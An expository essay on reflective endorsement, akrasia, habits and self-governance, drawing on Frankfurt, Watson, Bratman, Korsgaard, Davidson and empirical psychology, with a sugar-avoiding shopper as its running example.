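# Values People Endorse on Reflection and Values That Guide Them in the Moment

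## What do "endorsed" and "activated" mean?

People often approve of a value on reflection but act on something else when a situation prompts them. Philosophers have argued about this gap since Socrates, who denied that anyone knowingly takes the worse course, and psychologists and economists now study it too. A shopper who wants to eat less sugar might plan around this gap. She knows she will probably want a bag of toffees if she walks down the sweets aisle, so she takes a longer route through the supermarket and finishes her shopping without seeing any sweets.

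Eating less sugar is one of the shopper's *values* in the broad sense of something a person treats as important in deciding how to act. Honesty and a tidy desk can also be values in this sense. Some psychologists use the word more narrowly. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) reserves it for beliefs about desirable goals, such as security or benevolence, that apply across many situations and that a person ranks by importance. By that definition, the shopper's aim would be at most a specific expression of a broader value.

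She also approves of the aim. At some point she considered whether she wanted it to guide her and decided that she did. That approval is *reflective endorsement*, and a value that has it is an *endorsed value*, whether or not it is influencing her now. Even while asleep, she still endorses eating less sugar, much as she still knows French. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard hold, in different ways, that such approval also gives the value a special authority, but that is a separate question.

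*Activation* is the degree to which a value or an impulse is influencing attention and choice at a given moment, and it can change by the minute. The shopper's aim is highly active as she plans her route and almost inactive while she compares washing powders, though she endorses it equally throughout. Similarly, Schwartz argues that values in the narrower sense influence action only when they are important to the person and also relevant in the context, and so likely to become active.

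An *impulse* is a momentary pull towards an action, such as buying the toffees or comforting a crying child, which the person may or may not endorse. A *trigger* is a feature of the situation that activates an impulse, here the sight of the bags on the shelf. Psychologists reporting experiments usually call it a "cue". Not every impulse is a temptation. Hofmann, Kotabe and colleagues (2015), in *Desire and Desire Regulation*, say that a person is tempted only when she desires to do something and also has reason not to do it. The toffees tempt this shopper, but they don't tempt the shopper behind her, who likes them and sees no reason to avoid sugar.

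The detour is a mild *pre-commitment*, which means acting now to remove, penalise or make less tempting an option one expects to want later. It is mild because she could still turn back and buy the toffees. Bringing only enough cash for the items on her list would be a stronger pre-commitment. The detour is also an example of *situation selection*, which means choosing situations that will not trigger an unwanted impulse. *Situational Strategies for Self-Control*, a paper that applies the process model of self-control from psychology, gives similar examples, including a partygoer who sits far from the drinks and a student who goes to the library without a phone.

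### Three questions about the same purchase

Suppose that one week a stack of pallets blocks the long way round. The shopper walks down the sweets aisle and buys the toffees.

What caused her to buy them is an empirical question. The cause might have been the sight of the bag, hunger, or a habit of buying something nice on Fridays.

One can also ask whether the aim of eating less sugar is more truly hers than the wish for toffee. Finding out which attitude caused her action does not settle this, because she might disown that attitude. But the aim is not obviously more hers either, since she might have picked it up from a magazine last month, while her love of toffee goes back to her grandmother's kitchen.

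One can also ask what she should do next week, given how she will probably behave if she goes down the aisle. Moral philosophers debate questions like this. *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the debate with the example of a guest invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing the guest can do is accept and be pleasant. The worst is to accept, get drunk and ruin the day, which she would freely do if she accepted. Declining falls in between. Possibilists hold that she ought to accept because she *could* behave well, while actualists hold that she ought to decline because she *would* not behave well if she accepted.

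If the short route saves the shopper a few minutes, her options rank in the same order. The best is to take the short route and buy nothing, the next best is to go the long way, and the worst is to take the short route and buy the toffees. An actualist would tell her to go the long way, past the cleaning products. A possibilist would tell her to take the short route and not buy the sweets. Her stakes are prudential, though, while the philosophers are arguing about moral obligation. They also usually write as if there were a settled fact about what the agent would do, whereas she has only a good guess. *Probabilism* presents a position in the same debate that allows for an open future, which is closer to her situation.

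These questions are easy to confuse, but an answer to one does not settle the others. If an experimenter showed that triggers drive a great deal of shopping, that would not show that shoppers only pretend to hold the values they endorse. If a philosopher proved that endorsement gives a value authority, the proof would not make that value influence shoppers any more in the store. And the detour might be good advice even if the craving is as much the shopper's own as the aim.

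### Four ways an endorsed value can fail to govern an act

We can't tell from the toffees in the basket why someone put them there. In her survey *Weakness of Will*, Christine Tappolet reports Amélie Rorty's observation that practical reasoning can break down at several points: a person may start from a principle that conflicts with their own ends, misread the situation, fail to draw the conclusion, or draw it and not act on it. A slightly different division is more useful for understanding the gap between endorsed values and behaviour.

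Sometimes the value never comes to mind. A man who cares that coffee growers earn a decent living is late to collect his daughter and grabs the nearest jar of coffee. If he had thought of the growers, he would have taken the jar beside it. He feels no struggle, because nothing in his thoughts opposes the choice. In the model in *On Integrating the Components of Self-Control*, a desire conflicts with an incompatible higher-order goal, and this conflict activates the motivation to exercise control. If the goal isn't active, there is no conflict to activate that motivation. Perhaps nothing in the shop reminded him of the growers, or a desire may have displaced the goal. Hofmann and colleagues argue that as a person dwells on something she wants, the desire can take over working memory until she temporarily forgets her other goals and values.

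A habit can also run without thought. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits*, define habits as dispositions to respond that are activated automatically by context cues that accompanied the response in the past. Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010), in *Can't Control Yourself?*, describe a person who is trying to eat less but has a habit of finishing everything on his plate. While he talks to the others at the table, the remaining food triggers the habit, and he may not even enjoy the last potatoes. Unlike the coffee buyer, who made a choice with one consideration missing, he hardly chooses at all. He could have his endorsed value in mind the whole time, even explaining his diet to his neighbour as he eats.

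In other cases, a person acts on an impulse while still judging that they shouldn't. Tappolet takes her example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. It is late and Sam is sitting by a bottle of wine. Another glass would be pleasant, but it would give him a bad headache, and he has an important task the next day. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to abstain, but he drinks it anyway. Philosophers traditionally call this *weakness of will*, or *akrasia*, which means freely and intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In the strict form, Sam must still hold that judgement while he drinks, rather than having changed his mind. Philosophers have long puzzled over whether strict akrasia is possible.

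A person's judgement of what is best may itself change temporarily under temptation, which is called a *judgement shift*. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton imagines deciding to work this evening while knowing that other things will be more attractive when the time comes. Suppose that by evening the worker thinks a film would do her more good, because she is tired and feels sure the work will go better tomorrow. If she watches the film, she does what she now judges best, though she would not have judged it best without the temptation. Hofmann and colleagues describe the reasoning that often accompanies such a shift, in which a strong desire prompts thoughts like "I deserve a special treat today".

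A judgement shift differs from an honest change of mind. If the worker had learned that her deadline had been extended by a month, taking the evening off would be sensible. Two signs of a shift are that it arrives with the desire and fades afterwards, but neither is conclusive. For example, a person can return to her old view the next morning out of guilt rather than conviction.

Holton's terms divide the last two cases differently. He identifies weakness of will with unreasonably giving up a *resolution*, an intention formed to withstand contrary desires that one expects to have. On his account, the evening worker is weak-willed if her decision to work was a resolution and she had no good reason to drop it, even though she never acted against her judgement at the time. Someone who accepts every argument for giving up meat but has never intended to do so is akratic without being weak-willed.

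The four failures can also follow one another within a minute. A craving makes the shopper forget her aim. Then she remembers it, but finds a reason why today does not count.

### Telling the failures apart, and treating them

Both failures can produce the same outward act, so an observer needs different evidence to identify each one. For the coffee buyer, it would help to know what he was thinking about, or whether a small sign on the shelf would have changed his choice.

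The evidence that an act is a habit comes largely from what the person has done before. Quinn and colleagues had students keep diaries of things they were trying not to do. For each unwanted act, the students rated how often they had done it before, from 1 (monthly or less) to 4 (several times a day), and reported whether they usually did it in the same place. The habit-strength score was the frequency rating if the place was usually the same, and 0 if it was not. The researchers measured temptation separately, by asking how good the act would make the student feel right now, on a scale from 1 to 5, so the same act could score high on both measures. Strong habits included biting one's nails and arriving late, and strong temptations included eating too late at night.

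Those two scores still would not distinguish Sam from the evening worker, since wine and films are both pleasant. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each of them judged best when they acted, and preferably before and after as well. If asked only the next morning, both might say "I knew I shouldn't", even though this would be true only of Sam.

The remedies differ for similar reasons. A reminder could help the coffee buyer, but it would do little for Sam, who already has the headache fully in mind. For habits, Quinn and colleagues favour watching oneself closely and stopping the response as it starts, because the learned association is slow to change. They expect the same vigilance to backfire with a temptation, because it keeps attention on the tempting object. Removing the object makes more sense there, and the object, such as a chocolate cake, is usually easy to identify. The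 cue for a habit can be harder to identify, because it can be almost anything that regularly went with the act. The researchers give the example of a smoker who does not realise that the entrance to her workplace, where she has taken many cigarette breaks, now prompts her to smoke.

For the evening worker, more thinking is likely to make things worse. Holton suggests that she keep her resolution in mind without reopening the question. He compares suspending a resolution to taking the bolts out of a sluice just to feel the force of the water.

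The shopper's detour is meant to prevent failures like Sam's and the evening worker's. She decides before she has the craving or the excuses that come with it. The detour would not help much if most of her sugar came from the two spoonfuls she stirs into her tea every morning without noticing.

### Governing without conscious thought

An endorsed value can guide a person without her thinking about it. Schwartz holds that people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, and that they become aware of those values when an action has conflicting implications for ones they cherish. Daphna Oyserman likewise notes, in *Values, Psychological Perspectives* (2015), that a value can affect a choice without being an explicit part of the decision. Holton gives the example of someone who forces himself out of bed at six every morning to run. After a while, when the alarm goes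 off, he puts on his kit and is outside before he has thought about it. His running is as automatic as the other man's plate-clearing, but he endorses what the habit makes him do.

So if the shopper, after some months, turns towards the cleaning products without remembering why, her value still guides her, by way of the routine she set up to serve it. One way to check would be to see what she did if she changed her mind about sugar. If she soon went back to the shorter route, the value had been sustaining the detour, but if she kept taking the long way for years, she was acting only from habit.

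## Does endorsing a value on reflection make it the agent's own?

The shopper's aim of eating less sugar and her wish for toffee are both hers in the sense that she has them. Some philosophers think the aim is also hers in a further sense, because she has thought about it and approves of it. On their view, she governs herself when she takes the detour and fails to when a craving leads her to buy the toffees. If they are wrong, taking the detour only means that one of her motives prevailed over another.

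Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, separates two purposes that an account of this further sense could serve. We could use it to judge what we may fairly credit or criticise a person for, or to identify which attitudes make her who she is. Scanlon reads Harry Frankfurt, who began the modern debate, as moving over twenty-five years from concern with responsibility towards an ideal of psychic health.

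### Frankfurt: wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt first set out his view in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) included in *Free Will*, a collection of papers. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat toffee, and a higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so he can understand them better. The doctor has a higher-order desire, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. A *second-order volition* is a higher-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act.

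Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts whose addictions have the same physical basis and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that a force other than his own drives him to the drug. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may feel the same two desires and reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, since the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. Frankfurt still thinks he takes the drug freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own.

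This kind of endorsement requires very little thought. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that someone may form a second-order volition capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. Suppose a smoker wants her craving to move her to smoke, and her only reason is that cigarettes go with her new coat. She has a second-order volition as much as someone who has thought about smoking for a year. The shopper did more than this when she considered whether she wanted her aim to guide her.

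### Why should the higher desire count for more?

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised what became the standard objection, that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. An unwilling addict who wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win has three desires instead of two, but this doesn't explain why the third is more his own than the other two. He could be a wanton about the third desire, not caring whether it prevails. A third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question.

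Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in the 1971 essay, where he says that a person can end it by identifying *decisively* with a first-order desire. Suppose someone wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. His commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so if he is asked whether he wants to want to want to concentrate, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise.

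Watson finds the appeal to decisive commitment either arbitrary or self-defeating. If being decisive only means refusing to consider further higher-order desires, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment gives a desire its authority, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because a person could commit himself to a course of action without having any desires about his desires.

Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He compares the decisive person to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever but stops once he is confident that further checks would give the same answer, so his stopping is not arbitrary. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he explains wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, meaning that the person has no active interest in changing where he stands, though he may still feel contrary desires. The shopper could be wholehearted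 about eating less sugar while longing for toffee, so long as she isn't divided about which desire she wants to prevail.

Satisfaction stops the regress because it is a condition of the whole person rather than another desire that needs support. But it is less clear that satisfaction gives a desire any authority. Michael Bratman has objected that people sometimes stop questioning their desires because they are depressed or worn out. Frankfurt requires the satisfaction to come from some understanding of one's own condition, which rules out the exhausted person. This requirement also makes the quality of the reflection matter, which it did not in his 1971 account.

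### Watson: judging that something is worth doing

Watson instead looks at where a motive comes from. In his narrow sense of "value", to value something is to judge it good or worth doing, and people can want things they don't value at all. For example, a mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, or a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything in favour of the act, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh.

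Watson describes a person as having two systems that only partly overlap. Her *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgements about the best thing to do. Her *motivational system* is whatever moves her to act. She acts unfreely when what moves her is disconnected from what she values. Watson identifies her values with the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool moment and without self-deception, as defining a good and defensible life. He admits that the coherent life-plan this suggests is something of a fiction.

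Watson also thinks these judgements have a special standing, because a person can disown any one of her principles only by relying on others she still accepts. She can't reject them all at once, because she would then have no point of view from which to reject anything. This answers the regress better than Frankfurt's decisive commitment does. Watson adds that people normally deliberate first about what is worth doing, and their answer determines which desire they want to act on. The shopper asks whether less sugar would be good for her, and because she thinks so, she wants to resist her craving.

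But the argument defends only her standpoint as a whole, not any particular judgement within it. It can also be hard to tell which judgements belong to that standpoint. Watson describes a man who was raised to believe that divorce is always wrong. The man now sees no reason to stay married, but he still recoils from divorce and feels guilty. Watson considers this aversion a product of upbringing, and no more a value than hunger is. He also concedes that shifts in judgement like the evening worker's make a person's values hard to identify.

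Watson himself raises two further problems. In a later paper, *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he grants that someone can throw herself into an activity because it is thrilling, without regretting it or believing it is the best thing to do. It would be strange to call that activity alien to her. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson asks about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose conditioning has shaped their higher-order attitudes along with everything else. They may have exactly the wills they want. He says in a footnote that this difficulty applies to his own theory too. Neither theory considers how people came to hold the attitudes that supposedly represent their own point of view.

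### Bratman: policies that hold a life together

Bratman, who supplied the example of Sam and the wine, looks for authority in planning. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the fact that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as persisting through projects that take time. Some of these policies are *self-governing policies*, which concern whether to treat a certain desire as a justifying reason when deciding what to do. If the shopper has a policy of giving no weight to cravings for sweets, she may still feel a craving in the aisle, but she won't count it as a reason to buy them.

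Bratman adapts John Locke's view of personal identity, on which the woman who plans on Monday is the same person who shops on Friday because of psychological links, such as memories and the intentions she forms on Monday and carries out on Friday. Policies create and maintain many of these links. Bratman argues that a policy can therefore represent where she stands in a way that a passing craving can't. He answers the regress by arguing that a policy gets its standing from this role in her life over time, so it doesn't need the backing of a further desire. He adds that she must be satisfied with the policy, meaning that none of her other self-governing policies challenges it.

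His account handles some choices better than Watson's. A person may judge that she has good reason to pursue any of several careers and then choose one. As Scanlon observes, that choice changes the reasons she has afterwards. If she chooses medicine over law, medicine becomes hers in a way that law isn't. A policy can explain this difference, but a judgement of worth can't, because she hasn't come to think medicine more worthwhile than law.

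But people can feel estranged from their policies too. A pensioner might have spent fifty years refusing to count his own pleasure as a reason for spending money. The policy has organised his life and is one of his strongest connections to his younger self, but he now thinks of it as something his father did to him. If he has adopted a contrary policy, Bratman can say that he is no longer satisfied with the old one. But if he only has a weary sense that the old policy was never his, Bratman's account still counts it as speaking for him.

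### Korsgaard: stepping back from a desire

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the experience of deliberating. She says that a human being can get some distance from a desire by turning her attention to it and "backing up" from it. The desire then no longer moves her to act automatically, and she has to decide whether it gives her a reason to act. Endorsing the desire means deciding that it does. Korsgaard thinks that calling something a reason just means that it has survived this scrutiny.

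Korsgaard holds that we scrutinise an act together with its purpose. In a case she borrows from Plato, someone is keeping another person's weapon and refuses to return it. He acts badly if he wants it for himself, but well if he refuses because the owner has gone mad. Following Kant, she tests the refusal by asking whether he could will acting in this way for this purpose as a law.

Which law a person gives herself depends on her *practical identity*, which Korsgaard defines as "a description under which you value yourself". A person usually values herself under several descriptions at once, such as mother, Quaker, psychiatrist or simply human being. These identities give her reasons, and she has an obligation not to do what they forbid. Someone who values herself as a psychiatrist, for example, won't repeat what her patients tell her. If a person violated an identity that mattered enough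 to her, she could no longer see her life as worth living.

Korsgaard accepts that reflection often fails to control what people do. She takes from the eighteenth-century moralist Joseph Butler a distinction between power and authority. A craving may have the power to move the shopper, but when she reflects, she can't help thinking that she ought to follow her conclusion, and she feels guilt or regret if she doesn't. Korsgaard takes such feelings as a sign that the part of us that acts concedes the right to govern to the part that thinks. These feelings can't be very strong evidence on their own, because Watson's unhappily married man also feels guilty about leaving, even though he judges that leaving is permissible.

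Korsgaard answers the regress by arguing that people who are deliberating can't regard themselves as one more of their competing desires. To them, it is as if they stand over their desires and choose among them, even if it may look to an outsider as if the strongest desire wins. The principle they choose by expresses who they take themselves to be. This leaves open why they should keep that identity. Korsgaard agrees that people can give up most of their identities, for example by losing their faith or leaving a profession. But she argues that nobody can act without some practical identity, and that this need comes from being human. She concludes that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing their own humanity and, she argues in further steps, other people's.

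In a reply published with Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself for breaking it. Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has a real obligation to keep the code, but she thinks he would find a deeper obligation to give it up if he reflected far enough. Few people reflect that far, so on her account the endorsements people actually make can give authority to terrible values.

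Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just watch what the unreflective self does. Korsgaard partly answers this by arguing that someone who has noticed her desires and acts on whichever comes along is treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and so has adopted a principle, though a poor one. That seems right for a person who shrugs and says "I felt like it", but less convincing for someone who watches in dismay as she takes another biscuit.

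### Can a desire we have backed away from still give us a reason?

Other philosophers, including Matthew Boyle and Richard Moran, share much of Korsgaard's approach but dislike her image of backing up from a desire. In their view, it makes a desire look like a brute force foreign to reason, and it is then hard to see how a craving for toffee could even be a possible reason to eat some. They prefer to think of desires as already expressing practical reason, rather like judgements with feelings attached.

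Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, defends the image against them by arguing that a desire can arise independently of reason and still matter in deliberation, as long as the will is of a kind that takes desires into account. The will is of this kind on Kant's account, because he held that all finite rational beings necessarily have their own happiness as an end. He understood happiness roughly as the satisfaction of their inclinations, so far as these fit together over a whole life. Satisfying her inclinations is therefore already one of the shopper's ends, so she has to consider her craving. She may then reject it because toffee fits badly with the rest of what she wants.

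Korsgaard can't simply adopt this explanation, because she thinks that a will with an end supplied by nature would not be free. She treats efficacy and autonomy as the essential features of an agent, and Pendlebury finds in them no reason why an agent should consult her desires. In her later book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard says that our inclinations direct us towards what is good for us. If she added that the will is partly a capacity to secure what is good for us, an agent would have some reason to consult her desires, but Pendlebury notes that Korsgaard doesn't explicitly say this about the will. The defence therefore vindicates her account of desire but leaves her account of the will incomplete.

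### When the unreflective side is the better one

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, who is escaping from slavery, travel down the Mississippi. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes he is helping to steal from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he decides to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. He concludes that he is too weak to do right.

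Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit for this. On her reading, Huck has talked with Jim on the raft, heard his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself, although he would never put it in those words. His reluctance is therefore more than sympathy that happens to lead him to act rightly, because he is responding to the very thing that makes betraying Jim wrong, which his considered judgement misses.

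Watson's account has trouble with this case. If someone asked Huck in a cool moment for the principles of a decent life, he would probably include respect for property in slaves, so his protection of Jim would count as a failure to act on his values. Watson could dismiss that principle as a product of upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. But the man with the aversion no longer believes that divorce is wrong, whereas Huck still believes that he ought to hand Jim over. Korsgaard can reply that Huck hasn't reflected well enough, and that if he did, his identity as Jim's friend would support protecting him. That is plausible, but it relies on better reflection than Huck carried out. Frankfurt's account has less trouble, at least with the later scene in which Huck writes a letter betraying Jim, tears it up and decides to go to hell instead. Huck sides with his friendship while still thinking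 it wicked, which Frankfurt can accept because a second-order volition doesn't have to be a moral judgement.

Huck's case shows that an unendorsed motive can be better than an endorsed one, but it doesn't by itself show that the motive is equally his. A more ordinary example from Scanlon comes closer. A husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but they never occur to him spontaneously when he makes plans with other people. He knows this about himself, so he always stops to consider her before he commits. She might appreciate the effort and still wish he didn't need to make it. Scanlon thinks her wish is reasonable, and that it would be odd to say the husband's spontaneous reactions don't fully belong to him when they matter so much to the marriage. Scanlon also thinks reflective judgement may count for more between strangers, where we mostly expect people to keep their reactions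 in check. On this view, a person's reflective and unreflective attitudes are both her own, and how much each matters depends on why we are asking.

### How far can we trust reflection?

One reason to favour reflection is that unreflective responses are often mistaken. Hilary Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), replies that reflective judgements come from the same fallible mind. If we need to check our first thoughts because they may be wrong, we need to check our reflective judgements for the same reason, and so on. This regress about reliability is much like Watson's regress about authority. Kornblith adds that people who look inward for the sources of their attitudes often invent them, and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

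Some of the evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

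John Doris builds a wider argument on findings like this in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He argues against the view that people exercise agency when accurate, self-conscious reflection guides what they do. Behaviour, he argues, often has causes that people don't notice and wouldn't accept as reasons if they did. In one study he cites, people paid more into an honesty box for coffee in weeks when the notice above it showed a picture of eyes than in weeks when it showed flowers. Later studies of watching eyes have had mixed results, which weakens this example. Doris still thinks people govern themselves when their behaviour expresses their values, and that they often manage this by talking things over with others, even when their explanations of themselves are partly wrong.

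These arguments apply more strongly to some uses of reflection than to others. In *Christine Korsgaard on Reflection and Reflective Endorsement*, Byrd contrasts Korsgaard's kind of reflection with the kind that cognitive scientists study using puzzles. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents and have to check the sum to see that the answer is five. They can do this without valuing themselves under any description. Korsgaard's kind of reflection does involve such a description, and there is no independently correct answer to check it against.

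The stockings experiment tests only whether people know the causes of their choices, so a person who is wrong about why she picked a pair may still be right that she wants to eat less sugar. Confabulation is a bigger problem when the endorsement depends on a belief about the motive. A man might approve of his generosity because he believes it comes from kindness. If he gives only when people are watching, he has endorsed a motive that he doesn't have.

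### Which side do people call the true self?

Much of the appeal of Frankfurt's account comes from the unwilling addict, whose craving seems foreign to him. Experiments suggest that this impression comes instead from observers' own moral views. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour that they considered morally good. People with different moral opinions also made different judgements about the true self. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from a feeling or a belief, so people weren't simply identifying the true self with reason or with emotion.

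Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, illustrates this problem by varying the addict case. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people say that the craving isn't part of her true self. Now suppose that heroin disgusts her, but her friends all use it and she wishes she could get over her disgust and join in. She rejects the disgust on reflection too, yet people tend to think that it belongs to her true self. To isolate the effect of endorsement, Knobe suggests a case in which neither side is obviously good or bad. Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about one subject, but whenever she reflects on it, she concludes that she should study another. He reports that most people identify her true self with her unreflective pull toward the first subject, which is the opposite of what the traditional view predicts.

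These findings describe how people use the idea of a true self, and people may use it badly. They remove much of the support that the unwilling addict seemed to give Frankfurt, because a reader who feels that the craving isn't really the man's own may only be judging that heroin is bad. Our reactions to the shopper may have the same source, since most people already think that eating less sugar is a good idea. The findings don't refute Korsgaard, whose argument rests on what deliberation requires and not on our reactions to addicts.

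### Backsliding and denial

People often say "that's not who I am" after doing something they disapprove of. In *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, White asks when we should believe them. His main example is Samantha, the speaker of a poem, who has always apologised to keep the peace, even when she wasn't wrong. She declares that she won't be that person any more, but White supposes that, like most people, she will sooner or later slip back into apologising this way.

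White answers by distinguishing two kinds of practical identity. Her *reflective* practical identity is Korsgaard's kind, the way she thinks of and values herself, and it changed when she made her declaration. Her *phenomenological* practical identity, a notion White takes from Steven Crowell's work on Heidegger, is the self that shapes how situations strike her before she thinks about them. It changes more slowly, so a tense room still seems to her to call for an apology. White says she has a *residual* identity, one that still shapes what she notices and feels drawn to do after she has disowned it. Her apology made sense to her at the time, which is partly why it disappoints her, so it would be a mistake to treat it as something that merely happened to her, like a muscle spasm.

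White then imagines a man who has promised to go to a family event but agrees to stay late at work instead. If he is self-ignorant, he sincerely believes that he balances work and family well. If he is resigned, he knows that he doesn't and thinks he can't change. If he is an aspirant, he has admitted the problem and is working on it, and he is torn about staying late because he now feels drawn to his family as well. If he is in denial, he half knows that he works too much but insists that nothing is wrong.

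The aspirant and the man in denial behave identically that evening, and both may say "that's not who I am". According to White, they use the words for different purposes. The aspirant is renewing a commitment, and if he is honest he will also admit that the overworking is still part of him. The man in denial is protecting the way he already lives. Because he treats his flattering picture of himself as the whole truth, he sees nothing to work on.

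On White's account, endorsing a new value does change a person, but she remains answerable for the old tendencies she hasn't yet overcome. She may slip many times and still be an aspirant, as long as she accepts that the slips are hers and keeps trying to change. Whether she does is hard to judge from a single evening, and she can be wrong about it herself. White concedes in a note that much of what looks like aspiration may be denial. Several months provide more evidence, such as whether the man has started turning down extra projects and how he reacts when his family calls him a workaholic.

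## How can people act against a value they still endorse?

White's aspirant stays late at work while believing that he should be with his family. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that nobody who knows, or even believes, that he could be doing something better will carry on with something worse. On this view, the aspirant must think it better to stay while he is staying. Socrates explains bad choices as errors of measurement. A pleasure close at hand looks bigger than the same pleasure further off, just as an object does.

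In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that Socrates' denial that people knowingly act against what is best contradicts what we plainly see. He explains such actions by arguing that a person can have knowledge without using it. Someone who is asleep, mad or drunk still has what he has learned but can't draw on it, and Aristotle thinks that anger and sexual desire can put people in a similar state. People can also use one piece of knowledge and not another. In Aristotle's example, a man believes that he shouldn't taste a certain kind of food, but also that sweet things are pleasant. He sees that the food in front of him is sweet, and because he has an appetite for it, he connects what he sees with the second belief rather than the first and eats it.

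This is an early account of an endorsed value that is not active. If the shopper were like this man, she would still endorse eating less sugar while she reached for the toffees. Her appetite would have changed only which of her opinions was guiding her. Aristotle also allows that a person may fail to use a particular fact. The shopper might be thinking about sugar and still not register that the yoghurt in her hand is full of it.

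Some people say "I mustn't" as they take a biscuit, which suggests that they are using their knowledge. Aristotle replies that the words prove little, since a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, and students can string together the phrases of a science before they understand it. But this doesn't fit Sam, who could sensibly discuss his headache and tomorrow's task while pouring another glass. Aristotle does say that some people deliberate and then fail to stand by their conclusion, and scholars disagree about whether his theory can account for them. Aristotle admits that Socrates was partly right, because passion doesn't overcome knowledge in the full sense.

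### Davidson's three principles

In the 1950s, the philosopher R. M. Hare gave a new argument for Socrates' denial that people freely act against their own judgement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Weakness of Will* sets out. Hare held that a judgement like "I ought to stop drinking" serves to answer the question "What shall I do?", and that only a command to oneself, "Let me stop", answers it. He also held that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command and is able to obey it does so. On this view, if a drinker says "I ought to stop" but keeps drinking, either he is unable to stop or he doesn't really judge that he ought to, and means only that most people would say so.

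J. L. Austin argues that people can give in to temptation without losing control of themselves. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he writes. In his example, an ice cream dessert at a college dinner is divided into one portion for each guest. Austin is tempted to take two and does, perhaps against his principles, but he doesn't snatch the ice cream or wolf it down.

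Donald Davidson agreed that such actions occur and tried to explain why they seem impossible. In a 1970 paper, he set out three principles that all look true:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *x* more than *y*, and thinks she is free to do either, she will do *x* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** If someone judges that *x* would be better than *y*, she wants to do *x* more than *y*.
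- **P3.** There are incontinent actions. ("Incontinent" is Davidson's word for akratic.) A person sometimes does *y* intentionally, while believing that she could do *x* and judging that, all things considered, *x* would be better.

Suppose Sam judges that abstaining would be better than drinking. If people want more to do what they judge better (P2), Sam wants to abstain more than he wants to drink. If people who intentionally do one of two things do the one they want more (P1), he won't intentionally drink. But if people can intentionally act against their better judgment (P3), he might intentionally drink.

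Davidson keeps all three principles by arguing that they concern two different kinds of judgement. Someone deliberating starts with conditional judgements, such as "in light of the headache, abstaining is better" and "in light of the pleasure, drinking is better". Sam can accept both without contradicting himself. He can then weigh everything together and reach an all-things-considered judgement, "in light of all the considerations I have, abstaining is better", which is the kind of judgement in P3. Davidson points out that this judgement is still conditional, because it is only about what the considerations favour. P2 is about the unconditional judgement "abstaining is better", which Sam has not yet made. Similarly, a detective can think that all the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it.

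According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Davidson thinks a person can base an unconditional judgement on only some of the considerations, and that such a judgement amounts to an intention. Sam moves from "in light of the pleasure, drinking is better" to "drinking is better", and he drinks. This breaks what Davidson calls the *principle of continence*, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons, but Sam hasn't contradicted himself. He has a reason for drinking, the pleasure, but no reason for drinking rather than abstaining. Davidson concludes that such a person can't fully make sense of his own action.

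The main objection is that people also act against their unconditional judgements. In Bratman's example, a friend asks Sam how he could think it best to drink, and Sam replies that he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam doesn't sound like the detective who is waiting for more evidence. But Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't reached a conclusion, because P1 and P2 rule out any other description.

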